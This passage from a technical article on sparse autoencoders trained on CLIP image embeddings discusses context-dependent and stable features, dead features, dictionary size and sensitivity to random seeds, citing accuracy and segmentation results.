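| ViT-L/14 | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

Removing the context-dependent features never hurt performance, which is surprising if they hold important information about the whole image. Many of them may instead encode the nearly constant pattern on outlier tokens. The paper's main example of such a feature fits this explanation, since the images that activate it most have little in common, but some other features in the group respond to related images.

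In the third row, accuracy also rises after the stable features are removed, so useful information must remain. It could be in the context-dependent features or in whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, since subtracting the stable features leaves both. Training the same classifier on the unreconstructed part alone would show how much of the accuracy comes from it. The difference was clearer on tasks that need local detail. When the task was to assign every pixel to a category, ViT-L/14 scored 26.7 unchanged, 26.4 without the context-dependent features and 13.9 without the stable ones.

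### Dead features, dictionary size and random seeds

Many features in an SAE may be dead, meaning they never become active. The SAE behind the image-generation test had 163,840 features, of which about 105,000 were dead. Dead features don't harm the reconstruction, but they make the size of the dictionary a poor estimate of the number of concepts in CLIP. A feature that never reaches the top *k* gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it can't recover through that loss alone. Ro and colleagues add a second loss that uses dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed, so that dead features can become active again.

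A larger dictionary can also make the live features worse. In the earlier example, "dog" and "snow" together reconstruct a dog in snow with a total strength of 10. If the dictionary has room for a third direction that points directly at that image, that feature can reconstruct it alone with a strength of about 8.2. Both sparsity rules favour the third feature. The SAE may then leave "dog" at zero for dogs in snow, so "dog" fails the requirement that it be high whenever a dog is present.

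Klotz and colleagues found that larger dictionaries trained on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings matched the human labels better, but their matched features tended to respond less reliably when one attribute of an image changed. They recommend a moderate size. The results of Pach and colleagues are consistent with this. Their average score peaks when the dictionary has four times as many features as the embedding has coordinates, although the best single score keeps rising towards 1.00 in larger dictionaries. That best score may be misleading, because a feature active on only two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1.

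The features an SAE learns also depend on the random numbers used to start its training. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several papers that criticise SAE features as fragile, including one by Paulo and Belrose whose title states that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. A direction that appears in only one of several training runs is a poor candidate for a basic component of CLIP, but it can still carry real information. The red-background feature predicted how the melanoma classifier would respond to changed photographs, and that result would hold even if another run had divided the same colours among three features.
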